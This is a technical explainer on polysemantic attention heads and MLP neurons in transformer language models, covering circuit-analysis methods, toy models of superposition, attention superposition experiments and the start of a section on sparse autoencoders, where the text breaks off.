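# Polysemantic attention heads and neurons, and why circuit components rarely have a single role

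## How circuit analysis gives heads and neurons their roles

A component of a neural network is polysemantic when it serves several unrelated functions or responds to several unrelated properties of the input. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network computes by studying its internal parts. Much of the work in this field is circuit analysis, in which researchers pick one behaviour of a language model, search for the components that produce it, and give each component a role label, a name such as "induction head" or "name mover" that describes its function. If a component also has other functions, its label describes only part of what it does, and any explanation of the model that relies on the label leaves out the rest.

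A circuit is a set of model components, with the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, these components are mostly attention heads and MLP neurons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a target task, whatever the subgraph does on other tasks.

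### What a head and a neuron compute

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding of the token itself, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, its final value is a plain sum:

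$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum \text{(head outputs)} + \sum \text{(MLP outputs)}$$

An "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ turns this vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token. Since every component adds to the vector, it makes sense to ask what each one contributed. This is a large part of why identifying the role of each component looked feasible.

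Attention heads move information between positions. To fill in position $i$, a head compares it with each position $j$ up to and including $i$. It computes a query from the residual stream at $i$ and a key from the residual stream at $j$, and multiplies them:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad q_i = x_i W_Q, \quad k_j = x_j W_K$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the width of the head, often 64 or 128 dimensions. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to one, and the head then adds a weighted mixture to the residual stream at $i$:

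$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a given token. A layer runs several heads in parallel, and "head 10.7" means head 7 in layer 10, both counted from zero.

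Elhage and colleagues found a side effect of this split in one-layer models. Once a head attends to a token with a given weight, what it writes depends only on that token, not on the position receiving the information. Even a very simple head can hold many word associations, but this restriction makes them interfere with one another. For example, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

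An MLP neuron is a simpler object. It belongs to the feed-forward layer (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time, and has a single activation value:

$$n = g(x \cdot w_{\text{in}}), \qquad \text{output} = n\, w_{\text{out}}$$

The function $g$ is nonlinear, and in many models it roughly keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The neuron always adds the same direction $w_{\text{out}}$, scaled up or down, whatever makes it fire. A head can write in many directions, so polysemanticity means something different for heads than for neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* why people hoped each neuron would have one meaning. Because $g$ acts on each neuron separately, training somewhat favors aligning features with individual neurons. (A feature is a property of the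 input that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space.) They report that in most cases, neurons still respond to apparently unrelated inputs.

### The induction head as a role label

If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat".

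The mechanism uses two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a "previous token head" attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream, so the residual stream at B records that A came before it. In the later layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, A, and its keys from those records. The query matches the key at B, so the head attends to B, and its OV circuit copies B by raising its logit. If no earlier A exists, the head attends to the first token of the text and writes almost nothing.

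Elhage and colleagues checked this by feeding their small model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though statistics about which words usually follow each other are useless on such text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) turned this test into a definition. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). They admit that the name had previously been used more loosely, for "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together". They describe scores on the new measurements as a continuum, with a clear subset of heads scoring far above chance.

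They also hypothesized that these same heads do much more than literal copying. They proposed that the heads match loosely as well as exactly, for instance across languages, and account for most in-context learning, by which they meant the fall in prediction error as a text gets longer. The evidence was causal for small attention-only models and mainly correlational for large ones. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) challenges the claim about in-context learning. In Pythia 6.9B, one of a family of open language models, removing "function vector" heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task at hand, hurt learning from examples in the prompt far more than removing induction heads did. This does not directly refute the earlier claim, because the two works measure in-context learning differently. But the later paper also tracks a head whose induction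 score falls during training while its function vector score emerges, which makes it harder to treat the induction score as a measure of the head's purpose.

A head that passes the random-token test can do induction, but the test doesn't show what the head does on other kinds of text, which make up nearly all of a model's input.

### Three grounds for a label

Labels usually rest on some mixture of attention patterns, direct effects on the logits, and ablations.

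Attention patterns are the easiest evidence to inspect. If a head attends from every token to the one before, a researcher might call it a "previous token head". Elhage and colleagues show such patterns on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, but warn that a single piece of text cannot give much confidence about a head's general behaviour. Patterns can mislead even about the text being examined. Many heads attend to some token by default when nothing matches, so a large attention weight may accompany a tiny output. Scaling each weight by the size of the vector it moves helps with this. Patterns also don't show what a head writes or which earlier head made it attend where it does. For example, the previous token head's pattern shows that it attends one token back, but not that the induction head uses its output.

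A component's direct effect on the logits gives partial evidence of its role. The final vector is a sum of component outputs, so the logit of any token $w$ is also a sum, to which each component contributes its output multiplied by the column of $W_U$ for $w$. Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution. A head that raises the logit of whichever name it attends to looks like a head for copying names. This method misses influence that passes through later components. For example, the previous token head may add almost nothing directly to the logit of B, though the whole mechanism depends on it. The attribution also covers only one run of the model on one prompt, and attention weights and activations differ on other prompts.

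Researchers can study a head without relying on particular prompts by reading its weights. Multiplying the embedding, OV and unembedding matrices gives a table of how attending to each vocabulary token would change every logit. Elhage and colleagues used the table's eigenvalues to test for copying, and 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model passed. They acknowledge that a matrix can pass and still lower the logits of some tokens it supposedly copies. In deeper models, the table covers less of a head's actual input, which no longer consists of raw token embeddings.

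Researchers test a component's causal role by ablation, which means replacing its output and measuring what the model loses. The replacement can be zeros, an average over many texts, or the component's output on a different prompt. The last is a form of activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer in *How to use and interpret activation patching* because it lets the experimenter choose what to vary. In their example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates components that carry the language. A component whose output doesn't depend on the chosen difference will not show up, however much else it does.

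The direction of the patch also matters. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. When either of two heads can produce the behaviour, ablating one may have little effect. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, for example, backup heads take over when the name mover heads are ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head can look less important than it is. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric and corruption method could also change the interpretation.

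A more basic problem for role labels is that ablation measures a component's importance, not its function. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that removing a polysemantic head disrupts all its functions together, so the resulting loss does not reveal which function was responsible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for several kinds of evidence: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. This is a good standard for a claim about a circuit, but it tests only one behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching results are not evidence about behaviour outside the prompt distribution that produced them. For example, held-out sentences about people and gifts can confirm that a head copies names in such sentences, but they do not show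 what it does in a Python file.

### What a single role would require

A component has a single role if one description predicts its behaviour on the full distribution, meaning ordinary text like the model's training data. The description has to cover where a head attends and what it writes, or what makes a neuron fire and what its output then does. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that if the description is in words, a person or a grader model could check every example in a dataset against it and notice those that don't fit.

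A description of a component's role has to rule something out. "Moves relevant information to where it is useful" fits every attention head and predicts nothing. A long enough list of functions ("copies surnames, and closes brackets in code") might predict everything the component does and still not describe a single role. Whether two entries on the list are one function or two is partly a human judgement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows for concepts that a network uses but that have no natural human description, so a component with apparently unrelated functions could in principle be computing one thing that nobody has a word for.

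With that caveat, they call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each produce a large activation on their respective inputs, and intervening on those activations influences the model's behaviour with respect to both concepts. A monosemantic neuron serves a single concept. The same distinction applies to heads, with functions in place of concepts.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons. This can help when the features are rare, but it causes interference between them. Superposition is different from polysemanticity, though the two are easy to confuse. In a made-up example with two neurons, feature P sets them to (2, 1) and feature Q sets them to (1, 2). Both neurons are polysemantic because they respond to both features, but later components can still separate the features perfectly, since twice the first neuron minus the second gives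 3 for P and 0 for Q. Adding a third feature, R, at (1, 1) creates superposition, because two dimensions now represent three features. The same calculation gives 1 when only R is present, which could be mistaken for a weak P, and no other weighting of the two neurons responds to P alone.

Ferrando and colleagues treat the two-feature situation as polysemanticity without superposition, but Luger and colleagues use "superposition" more broadly for neurons. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it has two meanings, later components need other neurons to tell them apart. Luger and colleagues count that as superposition by definition. Their argument about heads holds under either definition. A head can write the outputs of unrelated functions in different directions, and later components can distinguish them from that head's output alone, so a head can be polysemantic without superposition.

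A function is distributed when several components share it and no single one accounts for it. Those components can still be monosemantic if each contributes only to that function. Attention superposition combines distribution with polysemanticity, because an attention layer carries out more attention functions than it has heads by spreading them across heads. Luger and colleagues suspect that it occurs, but as of May 2026 they had no confirmed example in a real large language model, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists superposition in attention blocks among the field's unanswered questions.

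A label can also be misleading when a head performs only one operation. The label may be too narrow, naming one task when the head does something more general that the task is an example of. Or the head may perform the same operation in every task but improve the model's answer in some and worsen it in others.

### Why the algorithm depends on the labels

An unlabeled circuit is a diagram of components and arrows that does not determine the algorithm. It becomes an explanation when someone interprets what each part does. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the input tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that they computed different things. In models above 70 million parameters, a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

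Circuit analysis explains induction in three steps. The previous token head records each token's predecessor beside it. The induction head then finds the record that matches the current token and copies the token found there. The first step labels a whole head, and the other two each label half of one. If the previous token head also sends an unrelated signal to the same positions, the explanation remains correct for repeated random tokens. But it does not predict where the induction head will attend on text that triggers the other signal, or what else will break if someone removes the previous token head to stop the copying.

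## Toy networks with more features or tasks than parts

Nobody has a full list of the features in a trained language model, so it is hard to tell whether a neuron or head has several roles because the network ran out of parts or for some other reason. Toy networks avoid this problem because researchers choose the features and how often each one appears. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained such networks to find out when a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

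### Storing many features in a few dimensions

Their first network takes a list of $n$ feature values, $x$, compresses it into a shorter list of $m$ numbers, $h$, and then tries to rebuild the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The biases $b$ are learned constants. Column $W_i$ of the weight matrix is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ (its sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$, because some features matter more than others to a real network's task.

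How a network with two dimensions stores five features depends on how sparse the features are. When all the features are always active, the network gives each of the two most important its own dimension and does not store the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network stores only as many of the most important features as it has dimensions, however sparse the features are.

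To see why the ReLU matters so much, consider inputs in which one feature is fully active and all the others are zero. The loss on these inputs has two parts:

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\right)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j + b_j)^2$$

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is interference, the amount by which an active feature $i$ raises the network's output for an absent feature $j$. If $W_i$ and $W_j$ point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, which is the correct value for an absent feature. A negative bias does the same for small positive products. When features are sparse, most inputs have at most one active feature, so interference only occasionally adds to the loss.

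A toy network can drop features even when all of them are equally important. Differences in importance only decide which features it drops first. *Toy Models of Superposition* already included experiments with equally important features, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses equal importance throughout, describes a partial regime where some features overlap while others are still missing.

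### What two features cost in one dimension

The trade-off is easy to compute in the smallest case, with two equally important features and one hidden dimension. Suppose the biases are zero and each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other. An active feature's value is uniform between 0 and 1, so its square averages 1/3.

One option is to drop the second feature by setting $W = [1, 0]$. The network then reconstructs the first feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the second. It makes an error whenever the second feature is active, so the expected loss is $p/3$.

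The alternative is to share the dimension, with $W = [1, -1]$. Now $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only the first feature is active, at 0.6, then $h$ is 0.6 and the outputs are 0.6 and 0. If only the second is active, at 0.6, then $h$ is −0.6 and the outputs are 0 and 0.6. Both reconstructions are exact. Errors appear only when the features are active together. With values of 0.6 and 0.4, the outputs are 0.2 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.4, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two independent uniform values averages 1/6, and this error occurs twice, so the expected cost is

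$$p^2\left(\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{6}\right) = \frac{p^2}{3}$$

If each feature is active 5% of the time, dropping one gives an expected error of about 0.0167, while sharing gives about 0.0008. The error from sharing is smaller by a factor of $1/p$, which is 20 here. A network that drops the second feature can reduce its expected error slightly, to 0.0160, by always guessing that feature's average value, 0.025. Without the ReLU, the same shared weights would give an error of $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ on every input. The expected error would then be $2p/3$, twice that of dropping a feature.

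When the features differ in importance, sharing a dimension is better only if the less important feature is important enough. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance $I$. Dropping the second gives an expected loss of $Ip/3$, while sharing gives $(1 + I)p^2/6$, because sharing also damages the more important feature. At $p = 0.05$, sharing is better until the second feature is only about a fortieth as important as the first. At that point the best weights jump from $[1, -1]$ to $[1, 0]$, with no intermediate values. Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of jump in trained networks. They varied the relative importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the share of inputs on which features were active from 100% down to 1%, training ten networks at each setting. They found sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, sharing a dimension and giving a feature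 its own dimension. They compare this to a phase change in physics.

### Neurons that end up with several features

So far the toy network has superposition but no polysemantic neurons, because its hidden layer has no neurons in the usual sense. Rotating the hidden vector $h$ and adjusting the weights to match leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so no single hidden dimension has a special role. A transformer's residual stream is similar. An MLP layer is different because it applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

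Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were active between 20% and 50% of the time, three neurons represented one feature each, and the other two represented three more in a kind of binary code: one feature turned on both neurons, and each of the other two features turned on only one. When features were active 4% of the time or less, a different pair of neurons represented each feature. Five neurons form ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them, so each neuron helped represent four features.

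This network has an artificial feature, which Elhage and colleagues point out. Its task is to copy the input, and the hidden ReLU doesn't help with copying, so training tries to get around it. Their next task was one that needs the nonlinearity. The inputs can now be negative, and the network has to output the absolute value of each. Two ReLU neurons can do this exactly for one feature:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

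Given three features and six neurons, the network learned to use two neurons for each feature. With 100 features and 40 neurons, it had enough to do this for only 20 features. All 40 neurons were monosemantic when features were always active, and they stayed so when features were active 30% of the time. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly mixed. At 3%, a small group had become highly polysemantic, and these neurons handled the less important features. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. The network used these neurons for useful computation as well as for storing values, so a layer can be polysemantic and still do its job reasonably well.

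At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would see a single feature and name the neuron after it, missing the others, which would appear only among its weaker activations. Elhage and colleagues note that earlier work had described neurons in real language models in much the same way.

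They also worked out how some of the mixed neurons avoid corrupting the outputs. Suppose a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and writes to the outputs for A and B with weights 1/2 and 2. If A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, and it adds the correct 1 to A's output but also a spurious 4 to B's. If B is −1, the activation is 1/2, and it adds the correct 1 to B's output and only 1/4 to A's. Almost all the interference is therefore from A to B's output. A second neuron pushes B's output far below zero whenever A would have raised it, and the final ReLU sets the negative value to zero. Someone who studied only the second neuron might conclude that its purpose is to suppress B when A is present because the two features are related in the data, but the features are independent and the neuron is cancelling the first neuron's interference.

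The toy results establish that training can produce polysemantic neurons because sharing neurons among features lowers the loss. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear how far these results carry over to large models. They chose independent, sparse features and built networks with too few neurons to give each feature its own.

### Polysemanticity by accident

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues show that polysemantic neurons can form even when a network has enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Because weights start out random, some neuron will respond slightly more to a given feature than the others do, and training can amplify this difference until the neuron represents the feature. If the same neuron starts with the strongest response to two unrelated features, it may end up representing both.

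Such coincidences needn't be rare. With $m$ neurons, the chance that two given features start out most aligned with the same neuron is $1/m$. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 100 features has 4,950 pairs of features, so about five pairs should collide, even though 900 neurons could remain unused. If both features push the neuron in the same direction, the neuron can't distinguish them, and training strongly favors separating them. If they push it in opposite directions, the result is the $[1, -1]$ arrangement from the worked example, which adds no loss as long as the features never occur together. Even if they sometimes do, the added loss at $p = 0.05$ is only 0.0008, so training only weakly favors separating them.

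The two accounts are compatible, as Lecomte and colleagues say, but they have different practical consequences. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a penalty on the size of the hidden activations removes superposition but raises the loss. In Lecomte and colleagues' account, regularization is one possible cause of incidental polysemanticity, because it pushes each feature onto a single neuron while random initialization determines which one. A penalty that removes the neuron sharing caused by superposition could therefore preserve the sharing that arises incidentally.

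It is also hard to tell the two apart by looking at a neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, argues that polysemantic responses alone leave the cause open. To show that a layer of $m$ neurons holds more than $m$ features, a researcher would have to demonstrate that more than $m$ can be recovered from it, and a list of neurons with two labels each doesn't demonstrate that.

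### A neuron writes one direction, a head writes many

Luger and colleagues argue that a polysemantic neuron implies superposition, assuming that later components need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. The residual stream can also provide that information. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes from the company that makes the Claude models, Chen and Olah describe a neuron in a one-layer model that responded mainly to three unrelated kinds of text, including "it's" and "many of". No other neuron distinguished the three cases, but the model still made sensible predictions for each because the residual stream also carried the current token. They describe this as superposition between the neuron and the residual stream, so the general argument still holds if one counts everything that later components can read.

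Chen and Olah also trained a model in which the MLP output replaced the residual stream instead of being added to it. One neuron fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy". The model predicted words like "was" after weak activations and "acy" after strong ones, although no other neuron was active and only the strength of the activation distinguished the two cases. A simple case shows how this can work. Suppose a neuron's value $x$ is 1 for feature A, 2 for B and 3 for C, and the model scores the three features as $x$, $3x - 3$ and $5x - 8$. At $x = 1$ the scores are 1, 0 and −3, so A wins. At $x = 2$ they are 2, 3 and 2, so B wins, and at $x = 3$ they are 3, 6 and 7, so C wins. This code works only if the features never occur together, and it breaks the usual assumption that each feature has its own direction. The model was trained under unusual constraints,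 so the example shows that this assumption can fail but gives little reason to expect such neurons everywhere.

A head, by contrast, has as many independent directions to write in as it is wide. Consider a made-up head with two dimensions, and write its weights as

$$W_{QK} = q_1^\top k_1 + q_2^\top k_2, \qquad W_{OV} = a^\top u + b^\top v$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are perpendicular directions of length one, as are $k_1$ and $k_2$, $a$ and $b$, and $u$ and $v$. Suppose $q_1$ is present when the current token begins a surname, and $k_1$ marks an earlier mention of the person. The head attends to that mention, reads the person's identity from direction $a$ and writes it along $u$. Suppose $q_2$ is present inside an unclosed bracket in code, and $k_2$ marks the opening bracket. The head attends to the bracket, reads its type from $b$ and writes that along $v$. The head writes $3u$ for an identity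 signal of strength 3 and $2v$ for a bracket signal of strength 2, so a later component that reads along $u$ gets 3 in the surname case and 0 in the bracket case. The head has two unrelated roles and no superposition. A neuron with both roles would write $3w$ or $2w$, and a component reading along $w$ couldn't distinguish the bracket signal from a surname signal of strength 2.

The two roles can still interfere with each other, because the head has only one attention pattern. If both queries are present and match equally well, the softmax splits the attention between the person and the bracket, and the head writes $1.5u + v$, half the strength of each signal. If the earlier mention of the person also carries some of $b$, the head copies this along $v$ even though the bracket query never matched. So the arrangement works best when the two functions rarely apply at the same position and read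 from different tokens. A third function would have to reuse some combination of the two directions, which would be superposition inside the head.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, found that training can produce this kind of separation in the part of a head that determines where it attends. They added an attention head to the toy network of *Toy Models of Superposition* and trained it to attend whenever the current token contained a chosen feature and an earlier token contained that feature's chosen partner. To see what the head had learned, they used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of separate channels. Each channel has one direction for the query, one for the key and a number for its strength, and the directions of different channels are perpendicular. The two terms of $W_{QK}$ in the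 surname example are such channels.

Without an attention head, the 20 features in Franco and colleagues' toy network formed ten opposite pairs in ten dimensions, as expected from earlier toy results. With a head that used one pair of features, those two features became perpendicular to all the others, and the head had a single strong channel aligned with them. The remaining 18 features shared the other eight dimensions. Franco and colleagues then trained a head on 20 pairs at once, in a network with 100 features and 50 dimensions, and each pair got its own channel. This held until the number of pairs exceeded the width of the head, after which the least important features began to share channels.

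This supports the argument that a head can hold separate functions side by side. It also shows that the arrangement of the features can change during training to suit the head, which would be harder in a model where many heads read the same features. Franco and colleagues studied one head at a time and leave open how several heads would divide the work.

### More attention tasks than heads

In principle, a layer could also run short of heads. A skip-trigram is a pattern [A] … [B] → [C], in which an earlier token A and the current token B together predict C. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. They chose patterns that one head can't combine without errors, such as [0] … [1] → [4] and [0] … [2] → [5]. Both require attention to the same earlier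 token, 0, but the right prediction depends on the current token. A single head would mix them up, as it would "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". If it raises the score for 4 when it attends to 0 from token 1, it also raises the score for 4 when it attends to 0 from token 2.

When the data contained more of these incompatible patterns than the model had heads, each pattern was spread over at least two heads. Jermyn and colleagues interpreted this as attention superposition, by analogy with features stored across neurons. They warned that studying a single head in isolation could be misleading. They asked readers to treat the notes like preliminary experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

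Two months later the interpretation looked weaker. Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) that two heads are enough to solve a large number of such patterns perfectly. One head always attends to the current token and raises the prediction that would be correct if 0 had occurred earlier. The other head looks for a 0. If it finds one, it attends there and writes nothing. If it doesn't, it attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the first head wrote. Suppose the current token is 1 and the first head adds 5 to the logit for token 4:

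| Earlier text | First head | Second head | Total for token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains 0 | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| does not contain 0 | +5 | −5 | 0 |

The same two heads handle [0] … [2] → [5] and any number of similar patterns, because each current token has its own entry in the OV circuit. They are essentially a copying head and a negative copying head, except that they map each token to a fixed continuation.

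This is a strong objection to calling the original result superposition. The case for superposition was that the model had more patterns to learn than heads, but this shortage came from counting skip-trigrams. If the task is described as "predict the continuation of the current token, unless there was no 0", it has two parts, and the model has two heads, so it doesn't need to approximate anything or tolerate interference. Superposition of features is different, because five features in two dimensions remain five features under any description, and the network makes errors when the wrong ones occur together.

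Conerly and colleagues accepted much of this. They wrote that they "no longer feel certain" that attention head superposition is the best description, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space. They added that trained models don't separate neatly into the two heads of the construction, but divide the skip-trigrams among their heads. The practical warning from May therefore still holds, since a researcher who examined one head of such a model would see only part of the algorithm. But heads can be hard to interpret individually even when the layer has no more functions than heads.

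Jermyn, Olah and Conerly returned to the question in Anthropic's January 2024 update with a model much closer to the original toy network. They started with five imaginary heads, each with a random attention pattern and a random OV circuit that stayed fixed, both mostly zeros. The model had two heads and had to reproduce the combined output of all five after it passed through a ReLU. It used a single learned table of mixing weights to combine the five attention patterns into two and the five OV circuits into two.

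The connection to stored features becomes clear when one multiplies this out. Write $m_i$ for the two mixing weights of imaginary head $i$, $A_i$ for its attention pattern and $V_i$ for its OV circuit. If $X$ holds the residual stream at every position, the two heads together produce

$$\sum_{i,j} (m_i \cdot m_j)\, A_i X V_j$$

The terms with $i = j$ are the outputs the model is supposed to reproduce. The terms with $i \neq j$ are errors, in which one head's attention pattern moves information through another head's OV circuit. Their sizes depend on the products $m_i \cdot m_j$, just as interference between features depends on $W_i \cdot W_j$. Jermyn and colleagues found that the five pairs of mixing weights formed a geometric arrangement that strongly resembled the one for features. They saw it when the OV circuits were sparse, but usually not when the circuits were dense. This is probably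 because the error terms of a sparse circuit affect only a few output values, and the ReLU can remove the negative ones.

This is better evidence that attention superposition is possible, because the researchers fixed the number of functions at five and there is no obvious way to redescribe them as two. But the model received the five attention patterns ready-made and only had to mix them. A real head has to produce its pattern from queries and keys, and a softmax can't give a negative weight, so training a real transformer might not find these solutions. The evidence from trained language models is still only suggestive. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) split one model's query and key weights into pieces and found that most of the pieces had some weight in every head.

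### Independent computations in the same heads

The toy models of attention superposition don't show whether a transformer trained in the ordinary way on next-token prediction will use separate heads for separate computations when nothing forces it to mix them. To test this, researchers need data for which they know the separate computations.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) built such data from five independent random processes, or factors. At each step every factor emits a hidden symbol, and the combination of the five determines which of 432 visible tokens appears. The transformer receives only the tokens, and nothing marks them as combinations. To predict well, it must track the state of each factor. It could do this with one joint representation that varies in 242 dimensions, or with a separate two-dimensional representation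 for each factor, for a total of ten dimensions.

The trained transformers used the separate representations. In the residual stream, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation, and the parts belonging to different factors were almost perpendicular. Shai and colleagues got similar results with a residual stream of 480 dimensions, enough for the joint representation. When they added noise that made the factors impossible to separate without losing information, the models still began with separate representations and expanded into more dimensions only later in training.

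*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) studies transformers trained on factored processes of this kind and finds that each factor need not have its own head or group of heads, even though the information is neatly divided by factor. Some heads specialize in one factor. Others combine to carry out the update for a single factor, and some contribute to several factors at once.

The reason lies in what training constrains. To update its estimate of a factor's state, the model has to bring in information from earlier positions in the right proportions. Let $P_f$ be the operation that keeps only the part of the residual stream belonging to factor $f$. What matters for that factor is the total that all heads bring from position $j$ to position $i$:

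$$\sum_{h} a^{(h)}_{ij}\, x_j W^{(h)}_{OV} P_f$$

Training penalizes the model if this total is wrong, but many different sets of heads can produce the same total. For instance, suppose factor 1 needs 80% of its information from the previous token and 20% from the token before that, and factor 2 needs the reverse. One solution gives each factor its own head:

| | Attention to previous token | Attention two tokens back | Writes to factor 1 | Writes to factor 2 |
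|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

Another solution gives each position its own head:

| | Attention to previous token | Attention two tokens back | Writes to factor 1 | Writes to factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Head B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both solutions give the same total for each factor, so the model's predictions are the same too. In the second solution, though, each head works on both factors. A researcher who inspected attention patterns might call head A a "previous token head", which would correctly describe where it attends but not the two updates it contributes to.

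According to *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, the arrangement that emerges depends on the number of heads available, the course of training and the spectrum of the process that generates the data. The spectrum describes, among other things, how quickly the influence of earlier tokens fades. This plausibly affects whether two factors can share a head. If a token's influence falls to 70% of its previous value with each further step for both factors, one attention pattern suits both, and a single head can write to both subspaces. If it falls to 70% for one factor and 30% for the other, no single pattern fits, and the model has to use more heads or combine several.

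The study also proposes a way to separate the factors when heads mix them. Its "effective subspace attention" combines the attention patterns with what the OV circuits send to a given factor's subspace, summed over heads. In the two-head example, such a measure gives 0.8 and 0.2 for factor 1 under either solution. Effective subspace attention recovers the computation that the theory predicts even when the individual attention maps look uninterpretable. It requires knowing each factor's subspace beforehand, which is possible here because the researchers designed the data. In a language model, a researcher who doesn't know the subspaces would more likely start by ablating heads one at a time. In the second solution, removing head A would damage the predictions for both factors, even though the factors are unrelated.

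## MLP neurons in trained language models

To count a neuron's roles in a model trained on ordinary text, researchers must first find candidate features to compare the neuron with.

### Neurons and learned features in a one-layer model

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied about the simplest transformer that has MLP neurons, a one-layer model with a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens of varied text. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Another responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The second neuron is less clearly polysemantic, since "text that isn't in English" is a reasonable description of what it responds to. But the model has to predict different tokens after Arabic than after Russian, and this neuron's activation alone doesn't distinguish the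 two.

To find features, they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, wider network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here $x$ holds the 512 neuron activations at one token. The encoder $W_e$ turns them into a longer list $f$ of feature activations, most of which are zero. Each column of the decoder $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up these directions, weighted by the feature activations, to rebuild $x$. The vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned constants. Training on 8 billion activation vectors minimizes the average of

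$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

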